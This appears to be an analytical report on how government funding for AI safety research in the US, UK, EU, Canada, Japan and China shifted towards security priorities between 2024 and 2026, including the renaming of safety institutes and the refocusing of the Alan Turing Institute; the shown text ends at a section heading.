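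According to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026), talks were deadlocked on 20 November, partly over how much to spend on defence. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and many would rather extend the temporary law until they take control in January. Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate's appropriators, objected to "a windfall for defense contractors and crumbs for everyone else", quoted in Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). The general dispute over civil and military spending was therefore delaying the budget of an institute that both parties wanted to enlarge.

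The annual defence bill was also unfinished. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI failures and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on 14 July, when Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran.

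MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported in June that the Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents. That provision is about using AI more widely, while the House programme is close to safety research because engineers learn from recorded failures. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still had only the House's bill and the Senate committee's to compare. Lawmakers were still arguing over the final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

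### The National Science Foundation since 2024

NSF planned to run its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program for only two years from 2023. The program's yearly budget equalled CAISI's whole appropriation. NSF had already held the last round of the Fairness in AI program. Researchers can still apply for ordinary NSF grants to study reliability or bias, but those grants aren't labelled as safety research, so the amount spent on such work has to be inferred from much larger totals.

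The administration requested $655.2 million for AI research at NSF in fiscal 2027, less than NSF had planned for 2025. Most of this is general AI research, but if just 3 per cent paid for safety research, that would be nearly $20 million, more than CAISI had in 2026 even with its loan. Any claim about whether civil or security agencies fund more AI safety research therefore depends heavily on how NSF's unlabelled grants are classified.

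The administration has twice proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. For fiscal 2026 it proposed a 57 per cent cut, which Congress rejected, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. NSF received $8.75 billion, about 3 per cent less than the year before. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested a cut of nearly 55 per cent. House appropriators proposed a smaller cut, which COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) puts at 20 per cent. The Senate's draft would leave the budget almost unchanged.

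NSF expects to fund 7 per cent of competitive proposals, down from 18 per cent, if Congress accepts the administration's figure. The administration also wants to close NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which is well suited to fund research on how AI affects people's rights and opinions. COSSA, which represents social scientists, is campaigning to save it. The House bill contains no position on the closure.

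These cuts did not pay for CAISI's growth. The administration wanted to take $4.8 billion from NSF and add $16 million to CAISI, about a three-hundredth as much. It proposed cutting science spending generally while raising spending on law enforcement and defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts the proposed cut for the science agencies at 31.3 per cent and the proposed increase for the Justice Department at 13 per cent. These changes would shift the budget as a whole from civil to security spending, which would hurt AI safety researchers at universities along with biologists and astronomers.

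Even when Congress protects NSF's budget, the money may not reach researchers on time. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that lawmakers at the July hearing asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Kratsios said he did not know the details but thought NSF should be "more deliberative" about what it funds. In April, Trump had dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board.

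The White House budget office also wants political appointees to have more control over which proposals win federal grants. Congress has blocked the office's new rules until at least 11 December. Kratsios defended the change, saying that too few grants now support groundbreaking ideas and that awards would still depend on merit. Thousands of scientists have opposed the change.

The effect on AI safety research is not yet measurable from the budget. The number of proposals and their success rate would be better evidence, as with the biodefence grants after 2001.

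### Energy, defence and general AI spending

In fiscal 2020, the government requested almost equal amounts for AI at civil agencies and at the Pentagon. The newer figures are harder to compare because some are for research and others for buildings and computers, and Congress has approved only some of them. The table sorts them by purpose. The $5 billion for AI in science will come partly from NSF, so adding the rows together would not give a correct total.

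| Item | Sum | Status | Main aim | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | about $15 million | Appropriation and loan | Security | Safety research |
| Other AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | at least $45 million | Appropriated | Civil | Partly safety research |
| Shared AI computing for researchers, fiscal 2026 | $30 million | Appropriated | Civil | General |
| AI research at NSF, fiscal 2027 | $655 million | Requested | Civil | Mostly general |
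| Preparing scientific data for AI, Energy Department | $150 million | Enacted in 2025 | Civil | General |
| AI for nuclear-security missions, Energy Department | $115 million | Enacted in 2025 | Security | General |
| AI in science, several agencies | $5 billion | Pledged in 2026 | Mostly civil | General |
| AI infrastructure, Defense Department | $46 billion | Requested for 2027 | Security | General |

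The two sums for the Energy Department are the fairest comparison because they come from the same law, a tax and spending act of July 2025. Congress gave $150 million for cleaning and organising scientific data for use by AI systems, and $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to speed up its AI work. Civil science therefore received 57 per cent of the combined money, but neither sum was for making AI safer.

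The data will go to the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and datasets through AI and double the productivity of American research within ten years. The Energy Department has published 26 problems for the programme in energy, basic science and national security. Kratsios's $5 billion pledge is for similar work, including research awards and specialised datasets. Some of the scientists may have to make their models more reliable in the process, but the programme's aim is faster discovery.

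The shared computing, called the National AI Research Resource, lets university researchers use equipment they could not afford themselves. Obernolte argued that without it, only large companies could do advanced research, and they would do it behind closed doors. Some academics will use the resource to study AI safety, but a spending table will list their work as computing.

The Pentagon's $46 billion is about 70 times NSF's request for AI research, mostly because it would buy AI infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the government would own the infrastructure, and the administration wanted Congress to approve the money through a special procedure outside the regular defence budget. The senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel said in November that Congress had run out of time to do so.

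DARPA's programmes are a better guide to military spending on AI safety. In 2024 it requested $22 million for ASIMOV, its programme on the ethics of autonomous weapons, which was more than twice CAISI's yearly appropriation. SABER is also safety research by a broad definition, since its researchers look for ways that battlefield AI could fail. Counting only CAISI, the civilian institute, would leave out both programmes and the national laboratories' contributions to TRAINS.

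## Have other governments made the same shift?

Britain and the United States both gave their AI safety institutes more national-security work and later dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain also removed bias from its institute's mandate. To match this shift fully, another government would have to add security work and cut civil or rights-based work. Other governments have added security work, but cuts to civil or rights-based work are much harder to find.

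### The EU's rule on civil research

The European Union (EU) funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027. Its regulation requires "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The rule restricts a project's purpose, not later uses of its results. A university could win a grant for delivery-drone software that an army could also use, but not for a missile guidance system. The EU pays for defence research separately, through the European Defence Fund.

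The European Parliament has already voted to loosen the rule for the current programme, Horizon Europe. It approved a law that lets the programme openly support civil technologies with potential military uses, by 519 votes to 119, according to Reporter.gr's *ReArm Europe*. The law brought no new money, and Rihard Kols, the Latvian conservative who steered it through Parliament, described it as a smarter use of existing programmes.

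The larger dispute is about the next programme, for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed doubling the budget to €175 billion and admitting dual-use projects. It also proposed funding some projects aimed directly at defence through the European Innovation Council, which backs risky young companies. That September, research ministers agreed to admit dual-use work within limits, as reported in Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Members of Parliament were more doubtful. Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal* lists dual use among the objections they raised with the research commissioner in October.

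Supporters argue that Europe faces growing threats and that its rivals already combine civil and military research. They see little sense in paying two teams to develop a sensor that could guide either an ambulance or a tank.

EUA, an association of European universities, accepts separate, clearly labelled calls for dual-use projects. But it objects to the governments' text because making "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme and allowing dual-use work outside those calls could weaken the programme's civil character. This matters for AI safety because much of the work has both civil and military uses. A team that makes image recognition more reliable in fog, for example, may not know whether officials will class its project as civil or dual-use.

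That classification could affect who can join the team. In March 2026 Parliament's defence committee backed defence projects in the next programme, but wanted strict rules to keep hostile states and strategic competitors out of dual-use work. The committee's lead member on the issue, Costas Mavrides of Cyprus, said the restriction was aimed particularly at Turkey, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ օրենսդիրները նպատակ ունեն խոչընդոտել «թշնամական» երկրների մասնակցությունը Horizon պաշտպանական նախագծերին* (2026), an Armenian report that draws on the news site Euractiv. Restricting who can take part would be securitisation even if the research topics stayed the same.

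The member governments agreed on most of their position in June 2026. Their text, the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), would let the European Innovation Council support defence and dual-use start-ups but keep the main defence research programme under separate rules. Horizon Europe's large collaborative grants would also include dual-use projects from the start, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules*.

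EU governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the sum depends on the EU's overall budget for the same seven years. If they settle that budget by the end of 2026, they expect to pass the research law in 2027 and start paying grants in January 2028.

The EU is meanwhile expanding its separate defence funding. In October 2026 Parliament approved AGILE, a €115 million programme that will help smaller companies develop defence technology, partly by adapting civilian products. The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026) gives the vote as 536 to 101. Opponents of a dual-use Horizon could cite AGILE to argue that the EU can pay for military work without changing its civil programme.

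None of this money is specifically for AI safety. The governments' text discusses AI mainly as something for researchers to use responsibly and officials to monitor. Europe is therefore moving towards security in its general research policy, and the effect on AI safety grants will depend on calls for proposals that officials have yet to write.

### What the EU AI Office pays evaluators to test

The EU's spending on AI evaluation is easier to classify. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In 2025 it offered €9.08 million for outside help, divided into six lots. Five of them each cover one kind of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*:

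- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

The first two are national-security subjects, and loss of control is partly one. The last two are mostly civil or rights-based. The total is roughly an eighth of one year of AISI's budget, though it excludes the cost of the AI Office's own staff. Without the value of each lot, it is impossible to say how much of the money is for security.

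A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the weapons lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced AI models. A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model and at which steps it could help them. If one step is growing a virus in a laboratory, evaluators can write a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, on the practical problems that beginners fail to solve. They put the questions to each AI model and judge how much its answers would help an attacker make a weapon. *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), from the consultancy Technopolis Group, describes similar modelling and evaluation for sociotechnical risks.

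One member of FAR.AI's group, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had already won a contract from CAISI for biological evaluations. SecureBio (2026) calls the European contract its second major government contract. So a European regulator and an American institute with a security mandate are paying the same organisation for the same kind of test.

CAISI relies on agreements with developers, while the AI Office can use the results to require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, according to the European Commission's *Belgija*, a copy of the tender notice. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The AI Office therefore studies biological weapons as a market regulator, in the same tender as manipulation and social harms. Britain, by contrast, kept the weapons tests at AISI and said it would deal with bias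 elsewhere.

### Canada

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute belongs to the industry department, but security was among its purposes from the start. Ministers justified it by citing disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

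The institute divides its research between two organisations. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity. CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, chooses projects proposed by scientists and received C$27 million for this, more than half of the institute's original budget. CIFAR also made an economic argument for the work, that Canadian businesses were slow to adopt AI because they did not trust it.

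According to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025. Its programme covers bias, discrimination and deepfakes as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. One team is building a system to help civil-society groups detect disinformation campaigns. Another is studying how companion chatbots could harm vulnerable users.

Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that CIFAR's directors at first planned to focus on known and emerging risks and set aside the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's survival. A year later, CIFAR was supporting work closer to that concern, committing C$1 million to four Canadian projects in AISI's Alignment Project, with up to C$165,000 a year for each (Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

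The federal government announced much larger sums in 2026.

| Announced or reported | C$ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50 | The institute's first five years, including 27 for CIFAR |
| June 2026 | 50 | Expanding the institute's research, model evaluations and monitoring of risks |
| September 2026 | 150 | Yoshua Bengio's work on building safer AI |
| December 2026 | 2 | Cyber-defence research at the institute |

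Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reported the grant for Bengio, which is three times the institute's original budget. Canada's largest grant, like AISI's, therefore concerns the behaviour of AI itself. The December grant is for studying AI-assisted attacks, securing AI agents and detecting threats earlier. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced it days after the government disclosed an attack on its own systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The December grant may come out of the C$50 million promised in June.

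That June money was part of a national strategy called *AI for All*. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that the strategy also includes C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, more than twice as much as for the safety institute. The government also promised to update its privacy and online safety laws (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026), so rights-based aims remained in its plans.

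The strategy gives the security agencies a larger role. According to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, by the law firm Blakes, the government wants to work with police, security and intelligence agencies on research, testing and the use of Canadian technology against fraud, extortion and cyberattacks. This resembles the criminal misuse work that Peter Kyle assigned to AISI.

Security officials also got access to an important model first. In June 2026 Canada gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency (BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*). Ottawa used Mythos to test government and other critical systems. Soon afterwards the US government told Anthropic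 to withhold Mythos from foreign nationals (Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*). Canada's access to the most capable models therefore depended on American security decisions as well as its own budget.

In October 2026 Canada and Britain renewed an agreement on joint AI research. In 2024 they had called it a "Science of AI Safety" partnership, but they now called it a partnership on "AI security". The two governments plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

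The Canadian AI Safety Institute kept its name, and its description of its work, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, still includes fraud and impersonation alongside systems that hinder human oversight. The name is weak evidence of the institute's aims, however, because French uses one word, *sécurité*, for both safety and security. In the English press release of 2024, the responsible minister called the new body the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", which was probably a translation from French rather than an early change of policy.

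### Japan

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that also works on cybersecurity. The institute's first evaluation guide, from September 2024, covers fairness, privacy, misinformation and explainable decisions as well as security and misuse, a range close to that of AISI's original programme. But the guide is meant for other evaluators and does not show how the institute divides its own money.

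Japanese scientists have argued about military funding for much longer. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 that scientists should not take part in research for war, and took a similar position in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry began offering grants to universities and companies for basic research. The programme's yearly budget grew from ¥300 million to ¥11 billion in two years.

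In 2017 the council reaffirmed its earlier declarations. It objected to defence officials overseeing funded projects while they were under way, and it asked universities to review applications on ethical as well as technical grounds. Supporters of the grants answered that the research was basic, that scientists could publish their results and that a country may defend itself. As with American cryptography, the dispute was partly about control of the research, since a scientist could object to a sponsor's supervision without objecting to the subject.

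The council later softened its position on dual-use research. In 2022 its president, Takaaki Kajita, wrote that it was no longer possible to divide research simply into dual-use and other work. In 2025 Japan's parliament voted to convert the council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026. Critics saw the change as a threat to the council's independence.

The growth of the defence grants shows that Japanese science has shifted towards security, but the grants fund many fields. We would need a list of the AI projects they fund, and the safety institute's spending by subject, to tell whether AI safety research has made the same shift.

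### China

Chinese also has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese programme translated as "AI safety" may include protection against hackers, reliable software and political control of what a model writes.

Chinese official documents often combine civil and national-security aims. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise the *anquan* ("safety" or "security") of AI. The call appeared in a chapter on national security, but in a passage that also covered food, medicines and workplace accidents. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the party's Politburo that AI brought new kinds of risk, and called for laws, early warning and emergency plans to keep it safe and controllable.

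China's technical standards show the same overlap in more detail. A 2024 standard for generative AI lists 31 risks that developers should test for, including discrimination and privacy violations as well as content that endangers the state or conflicts with "core socialist values". A developer could use one test set to check whether a model insults an ethnic minority and whether it criticises the government. The first check protects people's rights, but the second may restrict their freedom of expression.

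The National Natural Science Foundation of China supports university research on AI whose decisions people can explain, a subject that DARPA funded for soldiers and NSF for citizens. China also has a national policy of moving technology between civil and military users, so the funder's civilian status is weak evidence of how the research will eventually be used. A useful comparison would need the foundation's grants sorted by subject over several years and some record of military spending on the same problems.

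### The international network

The clearest parallel to the name changes in London and Washington is the renaming of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". Unlike Britain, the network did not replace the word with "security".

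British officials said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. They also hoped that better testing would increase public trust in AI and lead more people to use it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became the network's coordinator.

Two months later, American officials gave a more political account in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), saying that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The two governments could agree on how to run a test even without agreeing on its purpose.

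In July 2026 the network still had the same members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a member before or after the change.

The network's work did become more clearly about method. Its early documents included a research agenda on the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes. Its first best-practice guide, which members completed in July 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, comparing results and getting a model to perform as well as it can (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). These methods are equally useful for testing whether a model is biased and whether it can help build a weapon.

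Some security questions still come up in work on evaluation methods. In an article for the network, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about evaluations but withhold dangerous biological, chemical and cyber material. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete products under realistic conditions, and France's wrote about what to test first when money is short.

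### Which cases match

| Case | More security work? | Less civil or rights-based work? | Match with Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU research programme | Yes, if the 2028 plans pass | Not yet known | Partial, and not specific to AI |
| EU AI Office | Security tests included from the start | No sign | Differs |
| Canada | Yes | No sign | Partial |
| Japan | Yes in general science, unclear in AI safety | Unknown | Too little evidence |
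| China | Hard to separate from civil work | Unknown | Too little evidence |
| International network | No clear change | Less emphasis on particular harms | Partial, mainly in name |

Canada has come closest to making the same shift. It gave security agencies a larger role and adopted the phrase "AI security" in its agreement with Britain. But it also kept paying for work on bias and disinformation, and its new cyber-defence grant is small compared with its spending on safer AI. The EU AI Office is the strongest evidence against a general pattern. Its contracts cover both biological weapons and social harms, under a law that gives a civil regulator reason to study both.

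## Do security priorities change which questions are studied?

When a funder shifts its priorities to security, a research project may stop, move to another funder, or continue under a new description. For example, a team studying why a face-recognition model makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people might lose its grant and disband. A charity might pay for the work instead. Or the team might keep using the same methods but describe the work to a security agency as making border checks more reliable.

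The public loses the research only if the team disbands, but redescribing a project can change the work over time. For example, a border agency will probably worry more about a model letting an impostor through than about it wrongly stopping a traveller. Work that moves to another funder is the easiest to miss, because the old funder's records show only that a project ended.

### The Alan Turing Institute before July 2025

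The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers the fullest evidence of all three effects. The government set it up in 2015, and its members are five universities and a civil funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Many of its projects apply AI to other problems, such as weather forecasting, and are not AI safety research, but by 2025 it was also doing more work on responsible AI and ethics.

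Defence was a growing part of the Alan Turing Institute's work long before ministers intervened. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that the institute's trading income rose from £3.2 million in 2020–21 to £15.6 million in 2024–25. Of the 2024–25 figure, £14.4 million, or 29 per cent of the institute's total income, came through the subsidiary that runs its defence and security programme.

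EPSRC wanted the Alan Turing Institute to concentrate on fewer subjects. In EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024), an independent panel found strong evidence of high-quality research but called for reforms. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), it then reviewed more than 100 projects, in line with EPSRC's conditions, and decided to "close, spin out or complete" 78 of them. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote that these decisions did not reflect on the quality of the work.

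The figure of 78 includes projects that the institute closed, spun out to continue elsewhere, or completed, and the institute did not say how many were in each group. The completed projects might have ended that year anyway. According to a spring 2025 press report preserved in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, the institute was shutting or offloading almost a quarter of 101 initiatives. Both figures could be right if most of the 78 were completed. Or the reporter may have confused the projects the institute was ending with those it was keeping, because ending 78 of 101 would leave 23, which is also almost a quarter.

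### The ministerial letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, who had narrowed AISI's mandate five months earlier, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. He urged the institute to "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Sovereign capabilities are technologies that a country can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers. Kyle also suggested changing the institute's leadership. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

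Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. In the passages the BBC reported, he was less blunt, writing that the institute should keep receiving the money it needed for its reforms but that further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had set out. He added that the government might review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. EPSRC had already awarded the institute a core grant of £100 million for the five years to March 2029, so his pressure concerned later funding more than that year's budget.

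The letter followed Keir Starmer's promise to raise defence and security spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, including up to 1.5 per cent of national income that could go to security in a broad sense. When reporters asked whether public money for the institute would count towards the target, Downing Street said only that the 1.5 per cent would include investments in the "overall resilience of our society". If research counts, officials have a reason to describe civil projects as resilience, much as aid donors have a reason to describe security work as development.

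The dates contradict Computer Weekly's claim that Kyle's letter led to the 78 closures. In April, three months before the letter, the institute's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that it would continue only 22 of its 104 projects. The annual report also dates the decisions to the year ending March 2025. The trustees signed that report in December, after the letter, when they might have had reason to present the cuts as their own idea, but Girolami's April interview makes that unlikely.

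An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) claimed that Kyle had told the institute to close most of its research programmes. The sentences that the BBC and Computer Weekly quoted contain no such order, although "reoriented" could amount to one in practice. The article also argued that the institute was to blame for the intervention because it had had little impact on British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major advances. In late 2024, 93 of the institute's staff had signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders. A weak record is a reason to reform an institute, but it doesn't explain why ministers chose defence as its new subject.

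By August the institute had told about 50 people, equal to roughly a ninth of its average staff the year before, that they were at risk of redundancy. Personnel Today reported that the institute was closing research on online safety, housing and health inequality. These are the clearest cases of the institute ending civil and rights-based work. The plan announced in the spring explains the closures at least as well as Kyle's letter does, so the letter may have had nothing to do with them.

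Innes and Gurr replied to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the institute's defence work, and said they would continue its health and environment work where this helped the government's missions and suited private funders, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Gurr also wrote that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. Innes announced her departure in September.

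### What the institute kept

The table sorts the institute's work by what happened to it, using its accounts and the announcements of 2025.

| Work | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online safety, housing and health inequality | The institute was closing projects by August 2025 | Stopped there |
| Projects spun out | Other organisations took over an unknown number | Moved |
| Privacy and security of national identity systems | The Gates Foundation gave £1.1 million in 2024–25 | Relied on private money |
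| AI for air traffic control | EPSRC and the air traffic company NATS paid; the institute presents it alongside its defence work | Possibly a new description |
| Digital models of patients' hearts, weather forecasting | The institute kept both as priorities | Continued |
| Defending power, water and transport networks against cyberattack | The institute started a new programme | Added |

As part of the new programme, researchers are building a tool that imitates the control system of a facility such as a water plant. When an engineer gives it a suspicious file, any malware in the file behaves as it would in a real plant, and the tool records its actions. This is a use of AI for defence, but the programme also includes benchmarks for AI agents that protect such networks, which is much closer to AI safety research.

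The institute's policy work has become harder to classify. It commissioned an outside review of its programme on digital society and policy, and now describes this work as a developing "function" that responds to demand. If that means waiting for a ministry to ask, its staff will struggle to start an inquiry that no ministry wants. Some work on ethics had separate funding from the Aphorism Foundation and the AI company DeepMind, which each gave £1 million for safe and ethical AI in 2019. Of this, £637,000 was left in March 2025.

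Defence projects can also include questions about explanation and ethics. *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, describes a two-year, £1.25 million programme led by the Turing's Richard Walters. His team is building AI that recommends which data an intelligence analyst should examine first and what to collect next. The recommendations have to be explainable, and the team will also explore AI ethics. However, the explanations are for the analyst, whereas NSF's fairness programme was concerned with the person affected by a decision.

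In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what ministers were doing to protect the Alan Turing Institute's other research from its new cyber-defence programme. Baroness Lloyd replied on 12 November that health and the environment remained two of the institute's three "grand challenges", alongside defence and national security, but she did not promise that either would keep its funding (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

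Five months later, a review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The terms of the core grant already called for a review at the halfway point, so it was not a response to Kyle, but the recommended mission was close to what he had asked for. Resilience is broad enough to include flood forecasting or hospital care, so work on both could continue under a single mission, though researchers might have to justify it differently.

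George Williamson became the institute's chief executive in May 2026, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*, and UKRI wanted a plan from the institute by September. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported "positive progress" on this measure. The institute could improve its value for money while studying almost any set of subjects.

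### NIST's agreement with outside researchers

The best-known change in America came in early March 2025, when NIST revised the co-operative research agreement for outside members of the consortium working with its AI Safety Institute (later CAISI). Wired compared the old and new versions in an article reproduced as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also dropped the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content comes from.

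NIST added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" to support human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It also asked one working group for testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI. The earlier version had encouraged members to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to B&T's *Trump wants America first AI in a bid to remove AI safety*.

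These changes of wording are documented, but their effect on research is not. Wired inferred that the government had become less interested in tracking misinformation and deepfakes. Two other outlets described a more drastic change. B&T wrote that NIST had told scientists to avoid considering fairness, and Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* said they had to remove all references to it from their objectives. A list of expected skills is much narrower than either instruction, and does not stop a professor from studying fairness with other funding. Members may still have learned from it which proposals NIST would welcome.

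Research on bias could continue under the new wording, but with a different target. Coefficient Systems looked for sex bias by changing only the names on CVs. To look for political bias, an evaluator could instead change which party the applicant volunteered for. The experiment would be almost the same, but it would not show whether the model treats women fairly.

None of the reported changes mentions weapons, cyberattacks or foreign spies. The agreement is therefore evidence that a government's political and economic aims can redirect research, but only weak evidence about security aims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick emphasised security when he renamed the institute three months later. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, April 2025) described the demand to remove ideological bias as a question of how far party priorities could shape the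 study of AI at NIST, an agency that has long guarded its apolitical reputation. In 2026 NIST brought the consortium back without "safety" in its name and called for members (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

### What AISI has studied since the renaming

From February 2025, AISI's mandate excluded bias but still allowed most of its other subjects. After it was renamed the AI Security Institute, AISI listed seven examples of its research areas. The table classifies each area by the main danger in AISI's description of it.

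| Research area | Question, in short | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help with cyberattacks? | Misuse |
| Safeguards | How well do protections prevent misuse? | Misuse |
| Alignment | Does AI reliably behave as intended? | Loss of control |
| Control | Can people oversee AI that is somewhat misaligned? | Loss of control |
| Autonomy | Could AI copy itself or evade control? | Loss of control |
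| Human influence | Could AI sway people's views and reduce their autonomy? | Effects on society |
| Societal resilience | How can society cope as critical sectors adopt AI? | Effects on society |

Only two of the seven areas are about people misusing AI, the danger Kyle emphasised when he announced the new name. Three are about AI escaping control, and two are about effects on society. None is about discrimination or privacy, which were both in the 2023 plan. Classifying the last two areas as effects on society is debatable, because a study of human influence might be about hostile propaganda, and critical sectors include power and water.

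A list of topics is a poor measure of effort, since an area with one researcher takes up as much space on it as an area with thirty. AISI's grants give some idea of how much effort goes to each area. Of its three grant programmes, the one launched before the renaming had £8.5 million for its stated subject, effects on society. The two launched afterwards had about £32 million for other stated subjects, with at least £27 million (84 per cent) for alignment and £5 million for the Challenge Fund.

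Alignment research therefore continued and almost certainly grew, although much of that £27 million came from AISI's partners. Research on society also continued, but AISI has not launched another grant programme devoted to it since the renaming. Counting AISI's papers by subject before and after February 2025 would show whether its own staff shifted in the same direction.

Officials also kept using the word "safety". In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT described AISI as dedicated to "AI safety and security research" and said AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's role included advancing "the scientific field of AI safety", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For alignment, at least, the evidence suggests that existing work got a new description, as Kyle had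 claimed, and then more funding.

### Harms that a security mandate can miss

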